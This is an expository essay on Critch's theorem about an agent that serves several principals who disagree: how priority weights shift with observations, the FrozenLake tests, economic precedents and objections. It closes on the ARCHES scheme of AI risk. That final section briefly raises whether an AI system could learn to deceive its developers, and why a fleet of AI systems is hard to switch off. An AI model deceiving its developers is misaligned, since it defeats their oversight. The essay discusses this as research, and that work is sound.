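| **If red, all to Bob** | 3, 3 | 2, 21 | 0, 30 |

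Now suppose that the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, with a fixed weight *r* for Alice and 1 − *r* for Bob. Once it has seen the cake, there is no doubt about what each option will give them, so the colour has no effect on the scores. Giving Alice everything scores 30*r*, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting scores 20*r* + 20(1 − *r*) = 20. Critch and Russell go through the possible weights:

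- If *r* is below 1/3, giving Bob everything scores more than 20 and wins for either colour. Alice gets 0.
- If *r* is exactly 1/3, giving Bob everything ties with splitting.
- If *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake for either colour, and both get 20.
- If *r* is 2/3 or more, the same results hold with Alice and Bob exchanged.

The robot might break the tie differently for red and green cakes, and so produce a bet. Let *q* be the probability that it gives Bob everything when the cake is red, and *s* the same probability when the cake is green. Alice then expects 20 × [0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1(1 − *s*)]. This is at most 20, and it reaches 20 when *q* and *s* are both 0, meaning the robot always splits the cake. Critch and Russell write that Alice gets 20 when both probabilities are 1, which looks like a slip, because Bob would then always get the whole cake. The January paper contains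 the same remark. The proof still holds, because it only requires Alice to expect less than 27.

The robot can make one sort of bet by breaking the tie according to the cake's colour. If it splits red cakes and gives Bob the green ones, Alice expects 18 and Bob expects 29. But no fixed weight lets both of them expect 27.

Fixed weights work if the robot applies them before it sees the cake. With equal weights, the bet has the highest total in the table, at 54, and the split has only 40. But if the robot used the same weights again after seeing the cake, it would cut the cake in half and break the bet. Critch's theorem gives the weights the robot must use after each observation to carry out the plan that was best at the start.

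### The model and the theorem

Critch models the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with incomplete information. At each step, the world is in a state the agent may not be able to see. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state, then chooses an action. The world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. After a fixed number of steps, the whole sequence of states determines the utility. In the workshop example, the state is whether the machine is sound or faulty, the observations are jams and normal days, and the actions are keeping and replacing the machine.

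The standard model has one set of probabilities and one utility function. Critch gives each principal a separate version of the process, with that principal's own states, probabilities and utilities. The versions only have to share the same possible actions, possible observations and number of steps, so that any policy can run in all of them. The agent remembers everything it has seen and done. Its principals may even disagree about its sensors. In the January paper, Alice and Bob disagree about whether the cake will look red or green to the robot.

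The principals also have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They can still disagree because they start from different prior probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same priors cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. Critch thinks real people also start from different priors, since they differ in their genes and cultures before they ever talk to each other. Critch's theorem applies once the principals have heard each other out and neither wants to change their mind, though he told Filan that real people rarely reach full common knowledge of a disagreement.

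The theorem is that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that the agent always chooses an action *x* that maximises

*w*₁ · P₁(*o* | *a*) · E₁(*x*) + *w*₂ · P₂(*o* | *a*) · E₂(*x*)

Here *o* is the list of observations so far and *a* is the list of the agent's past actions. P₁(*o* | *a*) is the probability that principal 1 would have given in advance to these observations if the agent took these actions. It covers only the observations, so principals get no credit for predicting the agent's own choices. E₁(*x*) is principal 1's expected utility, based on its own beliefs updated on what the agent has seen, if the agent does *x* now and then keeps to its policy. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for principal 2.

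The agent therefore uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's beliefs to judge what is good for Bob. It then multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has observed. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the current priority weights, which set how much each principal's expected utility counts in the agent's objective.

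In the cake example with starting weights of 0.5 each, a red cake changes the weights to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, so Alice gets the cake. A green cake reverses the numbers and Bob gets it, so the outcomes are the same as in the bet.

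If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal. The agent can then drop them from the formula without changing which action scores highest. What remains is Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed weights, which Critch and Russell derive as a special case.

### Why the theorem is true

The proof starts by plotting each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The agent can also toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies. Each principal's expected utility is then a weighted average of what the two policies would give, so every point on the straight line between them is available too. The available points therefore form a polygon with no dents. For the cake, its upper-right edge runs through (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) and (0, 30). The even split, at (20, 20), is inside the polygon.

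Through any Pareto-optimal point, we can draw a straight line with no part of the polygon above or to the right of it. Every point on this line has the same value of *w*₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + *w*₂ × (Bob's expected utility), where the weights depend on the line's slope, and no point of the polygon has a higher value. So every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, as each principal calculates them at the start. The bet maximises this sum for any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

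The reverse also holds. If a policy maximises the sum and both weights are positive, no other policy can be better for one principal and at least as good for the other, because it would have a higher sum. But an agent that gives Bob zero weight could waste something that only Bob wants, which would not be Pareto-optimal in the usual sense. The January paper avoids this problem with a looser definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both principals.

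Next, Critch replaces the two principals with a single imaginary one. Suppose that before the agent starts, a secret coin toss picks Alice with probability *w*₁ and Bob with probability *w*₂. The world then works as the chosen person believes, and only that person's utility counts. The agent's expected utility is *w*₁ times the utility Alice expects plus *w*₂ times the utility Bob expects, which is the same weighted sum. So a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals exactly when it is the best policy for one agent that doesn't know whose world it is in.

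The last step uses Bayes' rule. An agent with a single utility function does best by choosing, at every step, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has seen. Its observations are evidence about the coin. After observations *o*, the probability that the coin came up "Alice" is proportional to *w*₁ · P₁(*o* | *a*), and the probability of "Bob" is proportional to *w*₂ · P₂(*o* | *a*). The expected utility of an action *x* is the probability of "Alice" times E₁(*x*) plus the probability of "Bob" times E₂(*x*). Multiplying this by a number that is the same for every action gives the formula in the theorem. If neither principal thought the observations possible, every action scores zero and the agent may do anything.

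Critch told Filan that the proof is just linear algebra, and that the only special thing about it was that somebody bothered to think about the question. He guessed that nobody had done so before because researchers who study decisions over time rarely work on the same problems as researchers who study disagreement. Economists had in fact long studied groups with different beliefs, though mostly without an agent that keeps observing and acting.

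The imaginary coin links how the world works to whose wishes are the right ones to pursue, two questions that are usually separate. Critch suggests that this could describe how some people experience morality. If someone's outlook is roughly a mixture of several pairs of beliefs and values, evidence for one set of beliefs will also move them towards the values paired with it. To them, this might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question by looking at the world. Critch offers this only as an interpretation, and grants that philosophers usually consider it a mistake to mix facts and values.

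### How the weights change over time

Each observation multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by the probability she gave that observation divided by the probability he gave it. Bayes' rule uses the same calculation, but here it changes how much influence each principal has over the agent.

In the workshop example, this happens gradually. If an agent manages the workshop for Alice and Bob with equal starting weights, the first jam changes the odds to 0.30:0.12, the probabilities they had given it, and Alice's weight rises to 0.71. A second jam in a row raises it to 0.86 and a third to 0.90, but it never goes above 10/11, or about 0.91. After enough jams, both principals are nearly certain of a fault and predict the next day equally well, so new observations barely change the weights.

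If the machine runs without a jam, Alice's weight falls to 0.44 after one day and 0.40 after two, and it never goes below about 0.34. Alice and Bob want the same thing in this example, so the weights only determine whose beliefs the agent relies on more, whereas in the cake example weights calculated the same way determine who eats the cake.

If the principals never learn from what they see, the weights may never level off. Suppose the robot serves a new cake every day, and Alice and Bob both think the colours on different days are independent. Alice is sure that 60 percent of cakes are red, Bob is sure that 50 percent are, and Alice is right. Each red cake multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each green one by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 35 days with 21 red cakes, her odds are about 2.02:1 and Bob's weight has dropped just below 1/3, so the robot starts giving Alice the whole cake. After 100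 days with 60 red cakes, her odds are 7.5:1. After a year with 219 red cakes, they are more than 1,500:1, which leaves Bob almost no influence even though he was wrong by only ten percentage points.

Critch described this to Filan as a small bet that the agent settles at every time step, forever. Principals with inaccurate beliefs keep losing these bets, so their priority keeps falling. Even so, both principals have a reason to agree to this, because each expects the shifting weights to work in their favour, though they can't both be right. In the original cake example, Alice expects a 90 percent chance of a weight of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of a weight of 0.1, an average of 0.82. Bob also expects an average of 0.82 for himself.

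If the agent observes something that one principal considered impossible, that principal's weight becomes zero and stays there, because each later update multiplies the existing weight.

### Testing an agent on a frozen lake

Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell, who were colleagues at CHAI, published a third version of the theorem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) and tried it out on a small problem. They used FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid and gets a reward for reaching a goal. They modified it to have two kinds of goal, one for each principal.

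Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't intend to enter. The agent always knows its position, but it doesn't know which principal is right about the ice. Under the construction in the proof, it treats the question of who is right as the question of which goal gives a reward.

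To find a policy, Desai and colleagues used point-based value iteration, which calculates the long-run value of acting well from a sample of possible beliefs, 331 in this case. It starts with rough estimates and repeatedly improves the value at each sampled belief by looking one step ahead. The agent then uses these values to choose actions at the beliefs in between. The agent has both principals' models from the start and plans with them, rather than learning how its world works by trial and error, as "reinforcement learning" in the paper's title might suggest. One of the reviewers for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, pointed this out.

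In one run, every move succeeded. The agent first headed for goal 2, in the top-right corner, but after eight moves it turned downwards and went to goal 1 instead. Principal 1 had been certain that every move would succeed. Principal 2 had given each move a 0.8 probability of success, so eight successes had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The eight successes therefore multiplied principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's by about 6, whatever the starting weights were.

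In the other run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had been certain that this would never happen, so principal 1's weight immediately went to zero, and the agent headed for goal 2. Principal 2 had lost influence only gradually in the first run because principal 2 was less confident and had allowed for successes.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much the losing principal would expect from the agent during each run, since a principal who expects nothing more may want to end the cooperation. At each point along the two paths, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the losing principal's version of the world and averaged the rewards. In the first run, principal 2 expected a good chance of success until the agent turned, and then that expectation fell sharply. In the second, principal 1's expectations collapsed after the first slip.

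These experiments demonstrate the theorem on two short journeys and provide little evidence about larger systems. The agent could see its position, so the only thing hidden from it was which principal's model was right, whereas the theorem also covers worlds whose states the agent cannot see. The estimates of the losing principal's expectations are more informative, because they show when that principal would start to regret the agreement, while the theorem is about what the principals prefer at the start. Critch and Russell made a similar point about contracts, which they expect to contain hidden bets whenever the parties have different beliefs. Such a contract can attract both sides, but it only works if they are still willing to honour it after one of them has lost the bet.

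### Sharing an agent instead of racing to build one

Critch wanted to make sharing an AI system more attractive to powerful groups than competing. If two nations can't agree on what a joint system should do, each may build its own. They could then end up in an arms race that leaves neither enough time to make its system safe. Critch and Russell write that Critch's main motivation was to start a research programme aimed at preventing this. They also mention more ordinary uses, such as an office assistant that a whole team controls, household robots that belong to a family, and a security system shared by several companies or nations.

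Critch explained to Filan how Pareto optimality helps parties reach agreement. Each party to a negotiation has a best alternative, which is what it can expect if the talks fail, and it will walk away from a joint plan that is worth less. This is a needless loss if another plan would have been better for both. In the cake example, suppose that Alice and Bob could each expect 24 by buying separate robots. They would reject an even split, which is worth 20 to each of them, but accept the bet, which is worth 27. Nobody knows in advance how good the other side's alternative is, so making every possible improvement to the plan makes agreement more likely.

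MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the January paper, added an argument about AI safety. MIRI thought that a superintelligent system aligned with one group's values would differ much less from a system aligned with another group's values than from a misaligned one. If so, the groups already have strong reasons to cooperate. But developers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so they don't all see those reasons. A method that turns disagreements about the facts into terms both sides like could give developers a clearer incentive to work together.

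The theorem narrows the negotiation to choosing the starting weights, but it doesn't determine what they should be. As Critch noted, a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal, and no nation would accept being the one ignored. Even after the weights are chosen, they sometimes don't settle which policy to follow. If Alice starts with a weight of 9/11, the bet ties for the highest score with the plan that gives her red cakes and splits green ones. Bob expects 27 from the bet and 18 from the other plan, so if his best alternative to a deal is worth 24, he will accept only the bet. Critch left the problem of reaching a particular pair of expected utilities to future work, and suggested slightly altering the utility functions so that the edge of the polygon becomes curved.

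The theorem also assumes that each principal's beliefs and utilities are known. In practice an agent would have to learn these, and Critch added that the principals might then exaggerate, for example by overstating their best alternatives to get a higher weight. Critch and Russell acknowledge that aligning a system with a single person is already very difficult, and that this problem should not be ignored.

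Critch's work on programs that read each other's code gave him another reason to call the model incomplete. The model sharply separates the agent from its environment, so it leaves out cases in which somebody copies or simulates the agent. He cited his 2016 paper on such programs as an example of the "very strange cooperative equilibria" that might exist between the agent's copies. A better model would also cover the principals, because they too reason about one another while they negotiate. He ranked this as the hardest problem on his list.

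## Objections to an agent that settles its principals' bets

Critch's theorem describes how an agent must behave if its principals want Pareto optimality and have accepted that they disagree. Some economists think unanimous agreement no longer justifies a choice when people agree only because their beliefs conflict. Principals who still want Pareto optimality have to report their beliefs truthfully, choose starting weights, and not interfere with the agent once one of them starts to lose. Economists worked out much of the mathematics long before Critch, and their version makes some consequences of his rule easier to see.

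### The same rule in a market

In economics, a syndicate is a group that shares the proceeds of a risky venture. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, found a Pareto-optimal policy for a syndicate that pays dividends over time, in a solvable special case. He showed that the group acts like one person, whose attitude to risk and probabilities combine those of the members by explicit formulas. Wilson's theory of syndicates also covered members with different beliefs. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected the theory's main result by showing that linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for such a group to exist.

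*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) comes closest to Critch's rule. Its traders disagree about how often each state of the world occurs, and every day they buy assets that each pay out in only one state. In a Pareto-optimal allocation, each trader's starting weight is multiplied by the probability the trader gave to everything that has happened so far. Critch's agent updates its principals' weights in the same way.

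In the example with a cake every day, Alice is sure that 60 percent of cakes are red and Bob is sure that 50 percent are. Suppose each has $50 and they trade tickets on the colour of tomorrow's cake. If their utility grows with the logarithm of their wealth, then by Blume and Easley's formulas each divides their money between the colours according to their own probabilities, whatever the tickets cost. (Gamblers call this Kelly betting.) Alice puts $30 on red and $20 on green, and Bob puts $25 on each. A ticket that pays $1 if the cake is red then costs 55 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with $54.55 and Bob with $45.45, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. A red cake also multiplies the ratio of Alice's priority weight to Bob's by 1.2.

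Losing priority weight affects Bob differently from losing money, though. With $45.50 he can buy less than he could before, but with a weight of 0.45 he still gets half of every cake, because the agent splits the cake as long as his weight is above 1/3. He can therefore take many small losses without getting any less cake, until one more loss deprives him of half a cake a day.

Blume and Easley also worked out which traders still have anything to consume in the long run. They measure a trader's error by relative entropy, the average amount by which the logarithm of the trader's probability falls short of the logarithm of the true probability. If Alice is right about the cakes, her error is 0 and Bob's is about 0.02 a day. Each trader also has a discount factor, the value of a unit of utility tomorrow compared with one today. A trader's survival index is the logarithm of the discount factor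 minus the error, and the consumption of any trader whose index is below the highest eventually shrinks toward zero.

If Alice and Bob are equally patient, Bob vanishes. But if his discount factor is 0.97 and hers is 0.95, his index is slightly higher, and Alice vanishes even though her beliefs are correct. The priorities of two principals who discounted the future at these rates would shift in the same way, because discounting is part of their utility. So Critch's rule rewards patience as well as accuracy.

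The result also depends on what people can bet on. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that beliefs and discount factors alone determine who survives in any Pareto-optimal allocation. Markets reach such allocations when they are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event. In incomplete markets, traders' attitudes to consumption can matter too, and the market may not favour traders with more accurate beliefs. An agent resembles an incomplete market if it cannot observe something its principals disagree about, because it cannot settle a bet on it.

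In Blume and Easley's model nobody can influence which state comes next, whereas Critch's agent can, and its principals may disagree about how the world will react to its actions or whether its sensors work. This generality and the application to AI seem to be the new parts of the theorem. Critch and Russell cite work on bargaining by John Nash and Roger Myerson, but not the economists who had studied groups with different beliefs.

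### Why not give the agent one set of beliefs?

A designer who dislikes the betting might instead give the agent one compromise set of beliefs and one compromise set of values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this cannot work in general. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, that its values depend only on its members' values, that it adopts any belief all members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto-optimal. The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member.

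In the cake example, suppose the robot has its own probability *p* that the cake is red, and adds up Alice's and Bob's utilities with equal weights. The bet always gives one of them a whole cake, so it scores 30 whatever *p* is. The split scores 40, so the robot splits the cake, although both owners prefer the bet. It would choose the bet only if its probability and its weights both favored the same person strongly enough. For example, if it adopts Alice's 90 percent probability that the cake is red, it must also give her more than about 71 percent of the weight.

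Critch's agent avoids the theorem because it judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and so doesn't keep beliefs and values apart.

Someone who wants the agent to have its own beliefs can instead weaken the Pareto condition, but the agent's conclusions then depend on how it combines its principals' beliefs. In the workshop example, Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the machine is faulty and Bob thinks 5 percent, for an average of 27.5 percent. If the agent starts from this average and then sees a jam, it moves to about 65 percent. If Alice and Bob update first and the agent averages their new beliefs, it gets 52 percent. The same evidence can therefore lead the agent to different conclusions, depending on whether it averages before or after updating.

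Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem. Alice's odds of a fault are 1:1 and Bob's are 1:19, so the geometric mean is 1:√19, a probability of about 19 percent. After a jam, the agent's probability is 53 percent in either order, because the jam multiplies everybody's odds by five. Dietrich (2021) proved a general version of this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. A group that maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, and meets minimal Pareto and continuity conditions must add up its members' values and combine their beliefs geometrically.

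### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

These results show that the full Pareto condition conflicts with having one group belief. Philippe Mongin, who had proved an impossibility theorem of this kind in 1995, thought that the Pareto condition should be given up. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) called it "spurious unanimity" when people prefer the same option for different reasons. He assumed that everyone could give good reasons for their preferences. But he argued that an outside observer has to rely on the reasons behind a shared preference rather than the preference itself, and in these cases people have no common set of reasons for the observer to adopt.

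Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he is more than 5/6 (about 83 percent) sure of winning. Both are at least 85 percent sure. They can't both be right, but under the Pareto principle society should prefer the duel because both of them do.

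Gilboa and his co-authors therefore apply the Pareto condition only to options whose outcome probabilities everybody agrees on. They proved that society's utilities and probabilities must then each be weighted sums of its members'. If we average Alice's and Bob's beliefs about the cake, red and green are equally likely, and with equal weights the split beats the bet by 40 to 30. Gilboa and his co-authors claim only that the gentlemen's agreement does not justify the duel, not that the duel should not happen.

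This restricted condition also has a problem, because people may agree on a probability only because each has part of the information. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. Alice has seen only one switch and Bob has seen only the other, so both think there is a 50 percent chance that the lamp is on. They may agree to pay for a second lamp, even though they could find out whether they need it by talking to each other. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this kind of case "complementary ignorance", and *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) includes it among the objections to the 2004 condition.

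Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a milder test that doesn't require people to agree. One option beats another if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief.

In one of their examples, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether the price of oil will be above $100 in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so each expects to end up with $1.33. No shared belief would make both of them want this bet, so it fails the test. In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million or lose $1 million. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry puts up the $1 million for half of the profit, although he thinks the chance is only 30 percent. He would want the deal at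 any probability above 1/6, including Agnes's 90 percent, so it passes the test despite their disagreement.

The cake bet fails the test when the alternative is an even split, because Alice does better with the bet only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The bet also fails stricter versions of the test, such as one by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong that requires the shared belief to lie between the people's actual beliefs.

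A defender of Critch's rule can reply that the split may not be available. Suppose that Alice and Bob are rival nations and the cake is control of a powerful technology. If they race for it, the winner gets 25 instead of 30 because the race does damage, and the loser gets 0. Each is 96 percent sure of winning, so each expects 24 from the race, the same as from buying separate robots in the earlier example. Each will therefore again refuse the split and accept the bet. An outsider who thinks that the race and the colour are both even chances would value the race at 12.5 for each nation, the bet at 15 and the split at 20. The bet therefore passes the no-betting test against the race. It is worse than the split, but it is the only one of the two peaceful plans that both nations will sign.

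There is also a deeper disagreement about what probabilities are. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, we can derive both a person's utilities and their probabilities from their choices. On one reading, the probabilities are then only part of a convenient description of those choices, and a difference in beliefs is no more suspicious than a difference in tastes. Critch's formula fits this reading because each principal's probability and utility appear in it only as a product. Suppose Alice thought red and green equally likely but enjoyed red cake nine times as much as green. With suitable numbers, her products would be the same as before, so the agent would treat her the same way, and nobody would object to its giving her the red cakes.

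Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reject this reading because in practice we treat beliefs differently from tastes. We ask experts for probabilities but not for tastes, and a preference for apples can't turn out to be wrong. They also reject the opposite view, that probabilities are objective quantities, because rational people would then soon agree and have nothing to bet on. Their test is meant for the large area between these two views.

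Many people don't have exact probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that their own test may be too narrow for such people. Allowing for inexact beliefs also doesn't remove the problem of combining them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when people's beliefs are sets of probabilities, a variant of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting their tastes, even if everyone has the same set.

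Mongin's criticism concerns an observer who decides what is good for society, whereas Critch's principals are closer to voters or parties signing a contract. Mongin separated the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, under which a decision is legitimate because the people made it, and thought spurious agreement was a less serious problem for sovereignty. This is a good defence of the robot that cuts the cake, since only Alice and Bob are affected. It is a weaker defence of an agent serving two governments, whose bets would also affect people who never agreed to them.

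### When the loser wants to leave

Even if Alice and Bob are entitled to make the bet, one of them will regret it. When the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, whereas a split would give him 20. If he can insist on a split without penalty, he will, and so will Alice if the cake is green. The bet then always ends in a split, and they get 20 each instead of the 27 they expected. The bet works only if the loser faces a penalty of at least 20 for backing out.

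If the penalty is smaller, they can make a smaller bet. Suppose leaving costs 14, so a loser who leaves ends up with 6. After seeing the cake, the robot could toss a weighted coin that gives the winner everything with probability 0.7 and splits the cake with probability 0.3. The loser then expects 0.3 × 20 = 6 and has no reason to leave before the toss, though the agreement must still prevent leaving afterwards. The winner expects 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27. Before anyone sees the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 6 = 24.9, still well above 20.

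Critch's theorem has no such limit on how much a principal can lose, and a principal whose weight has fallen to zero gains nothing by staying. Principals who learn slowly may be easier to keep. In the example with a cake every day, Bob stops getting cake after 35 days, but he is still sure that half of all cakes are red. He thinks Alice has been lucky and expects her advantage to shrink. If he noticed his mistake, he would know that his share was unlikely to recover, and he would want to leave immediately.

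Publishing the agent's code, as in an open-source game, would let both principals check that it will carry out the bet. But the code constrains only the agent, so Bob can still unplug it.

### Hiding one's beliefs

The agent also has to know what its principals believe. Suppose it asks them and gives them equal starting weights. Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the cake is red, but he says 60 percent, while Alice truthfully says 90 percent. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, and the agent splits the cake. If it is green, Bob's weight becomes 0.8 and he gets the whole cake. By his true beliefs, Bob expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 instead of the 27 he would expect if he told the truth. By her own beliefs, Alice expects only 18.

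Alice can do the same by saying that the chance of red is 40 percent. If both do this, the weights never move past 0.6, and the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. The table gives Alice's expected utility and then Bob's, each according to their true beliefs.

| | Bob tells the truth | Bob says 60 percent red |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells the truth** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice says 40 percent red** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

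This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of them gains 2 by hiding their beliefs, whatever the other does, but if both hide their beliefs, they lose everything they could have gained from the bet.

Critch and Russell rule this out by assuming common knowledge, an assumption they call critical. In a footnote, they weaken it, writing that it is enough for the agent to have no way of mediating the disagreement. They also suggest that future systems could help principals share what they know, perhaps by giving more weight to those who share.

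The cake shows why principals might need to be rewarded for sharing information. Suppose Bob has good evidence that the cake is green, and showing it to Alice would convince her. If he shows it before they sign, they will both be 90 percent sure of green. With equal weights the robot will then split the cake, so showing the evidence lowers Bob's expected utility from 27 to 20. Alice could promise in advance to let his weight rise to 2/3. At that weight the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving Bob all of it, so it can choose at random. If it gives him everything with probability 0.7, Bob expects 27, the same as from the bet. Alice expects 6, which is more than the 3 she would now expect from the bet.

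The no-betting test avoids some of this trouble because nobody needs to report a belief. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler note that someone who knows people's utilities can check whether any shared belief would justify a deal. People show whether they want the deal by accepting or refusing it. The test still requires knowing their utilities, which they can also misstate.

### Where the starting weights come from

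The theorem works with any starting weights, so the principals have to agree on them in some other way. Nash's bargaining theory is one way to do so. It starts from the disagreement point, the pair of best alternatives the two sides would have without a deal. The two sides then choose the plan with the largest product of their gains over that point. Doubling all of Alice's utilities doubles every product and so doesn't change the plan, whereas in a weighted sum it would double her weight.

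If Alice and Bob would both get 24 without a deal, the bet gives each of them a gain of 3, and no other plan gives a larger product of gains. If Alice would instead get 26 and Bob only 10, the largest product comes from a weighted coin toss between the bet and the plan that gives Alice the red cakes and splits the green ones, with about a 69 percent chance of the plan that favours Alice. She then expects 28.4 and Bob expects 20.75. Nash's method also settles how to choose between these two plans when they tie at a starting weight of 9/11, which the weights alone left open.

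With this method, the difficulty lies in setting the disagreement point. If Alice can threaten to reduce Bob's alternative from 10 to 0, the solution gives her 29 and him 18. She gains from the threat without carrying it out, and the mathematics does not distinguish a threat from a better offer elsewhere. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each side expects 28 from going it alone, no plan for the cake can satisfy both, since none gives both more than 27.

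Critch returned to this gap in 2022, in a series of posts arguing that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries, such as the one between a household and its neighbours. With such a concept, the parties could define the disagreement point as the outcome in which neither side intrudes on the other, so Alice's threat would not count. But they would still have to agree on where the boundaries are, which is what many conflicts are about.

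### Principals who keep acting

In the theorem, the principals choose a policy and then do nothing more. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually remain in the agent's environment, and that modelling this will be a separate technical challenge. One difficulty is that principals may be able to influence the events they have bet on. If Alice can get to the cake before the robot sees it, she can paint it red and win. If Bob knows this, he will also expect a red cake, and they will have no disagreement left to bet on. A nation that had bet on how fast a technology would spread could likewise try to change that speed.

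Principals also learn things that the agent doesn't see. Suppose that after 35 days, Bob accepts that 60 percent of the cakes are red. Under the original policy, the agent keeps judging his predictions by his old belief, so his weight keeps falling. He would like it to use his new belief, which would freeze the ratio of Alice's weight to his at about 2 to 1. Alice has no reason to agree, because the original contract gives her almost all the influence within a year. If the agent accepted new beliefs on request, a principal could change them just before each observation, and the reporting problem would recur every day.

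Arnaud Fickinger, with Critch, Russell and two others, studied a 2020 model called a multi-principal assistance game. A robot watches what several people choose, works out what they want, and then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. The people know that it is learning from them, so they may choose something they don't want in order to mislead it, but they give something up each time they do. The model covers people who want different things, but not the disagreements about facts that produce bets in Critch's theorem.

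## Sorting AI risk by how many people and how many AI systems are involved

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sorted problems by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved. Their scheme includes both open-source games, where each principal has its own program, and the setting of Critch's 2017 theorem, where several principals share one agent. They wrote for AI researchers who already worried about human extinction and wanted to know what they could work on. They described 29 research directions and how each could backfire, but did not rank the directions or try to show that extinction is likely.

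They concentrated on extinction because nearly everybody agrees that an AI system is misaligned if humanity doesn't survive it. When principals disagree, it is hard to say what it would mean for a system to be aligned with all of them, but people can work on preventing extinction before they have settled what a good future looks like.

### Delegation and its four cases

Critch and Krueger describe what people do with AI systems as delegation. The usual word, alignment, means getting a system to behave according to somebody's values, which is fairly clear for one person and one system. With several systems, it could mean two different things, either that each one serves its own user well or that all of them together produce a good result.

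Delegation takes three abilities. Suppose Alice, a chief executive, delegates to her employee Bob. She needs comprehension, an understanding of what Bob can do and how he is likely to act. She needs instruction, a way to tell him what she wants. She also needs control, such as the power to cancel his building pass, in case he badly misunderstands her or stops listening.

The analogy is weakest for comprehension, because Alice can imagine herself in Bob's place but nobody can do that with an image classifier. Critch and Krueger cite researchers who trained a classifier to label images with 86 percent accuracy, then made it mislabel about 68 percent of the images by changing a single pixel in each.

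The scheme lists the number of people first and the number of AI systems second, so single/multi means one person delegating to several AI systems. A company or government counts as one person if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat it as one. AI systems count as several if they have fast connections internally but only slow connections to each other.

Someone with one household robot is a single/single case. Critch and Krueger put open-source games in this category, even though the subject began with two programs and two designers. Their reason is that developers can inspect an AI system's internal states and might notice if it were planning to deceive them, just as Alice might notice Bob trying to deceive her if she were good at reading his body language. They want to know whether a system could still learn to deceive its developers. The theorems about FairBot don't settle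 this, because two FairBots read each other's code perfectly, while developers can only partly understand a large neural network and have no source code for it to read.

A company that runs a fleet of AI systems is a single/multi case. Switching off a fleet is harder than switching off one system, because stopping them all at once can remove a service people need, and stopping only some can be dangerous. A hospital can manage if one doctor takes a sick day but not if all of them do, and a pilot who takes off as usual while the air traffic controllers are on strike endangers everyone. One research direction for this case concerns AI systems that build other AI systems. Critch and Krueger say that a system has a heritable purpose if the purpose is served by its own actions, by those of the systems it creates, and by those of the systems they create in turn. On this topic they cite MIRI's work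 on the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor.

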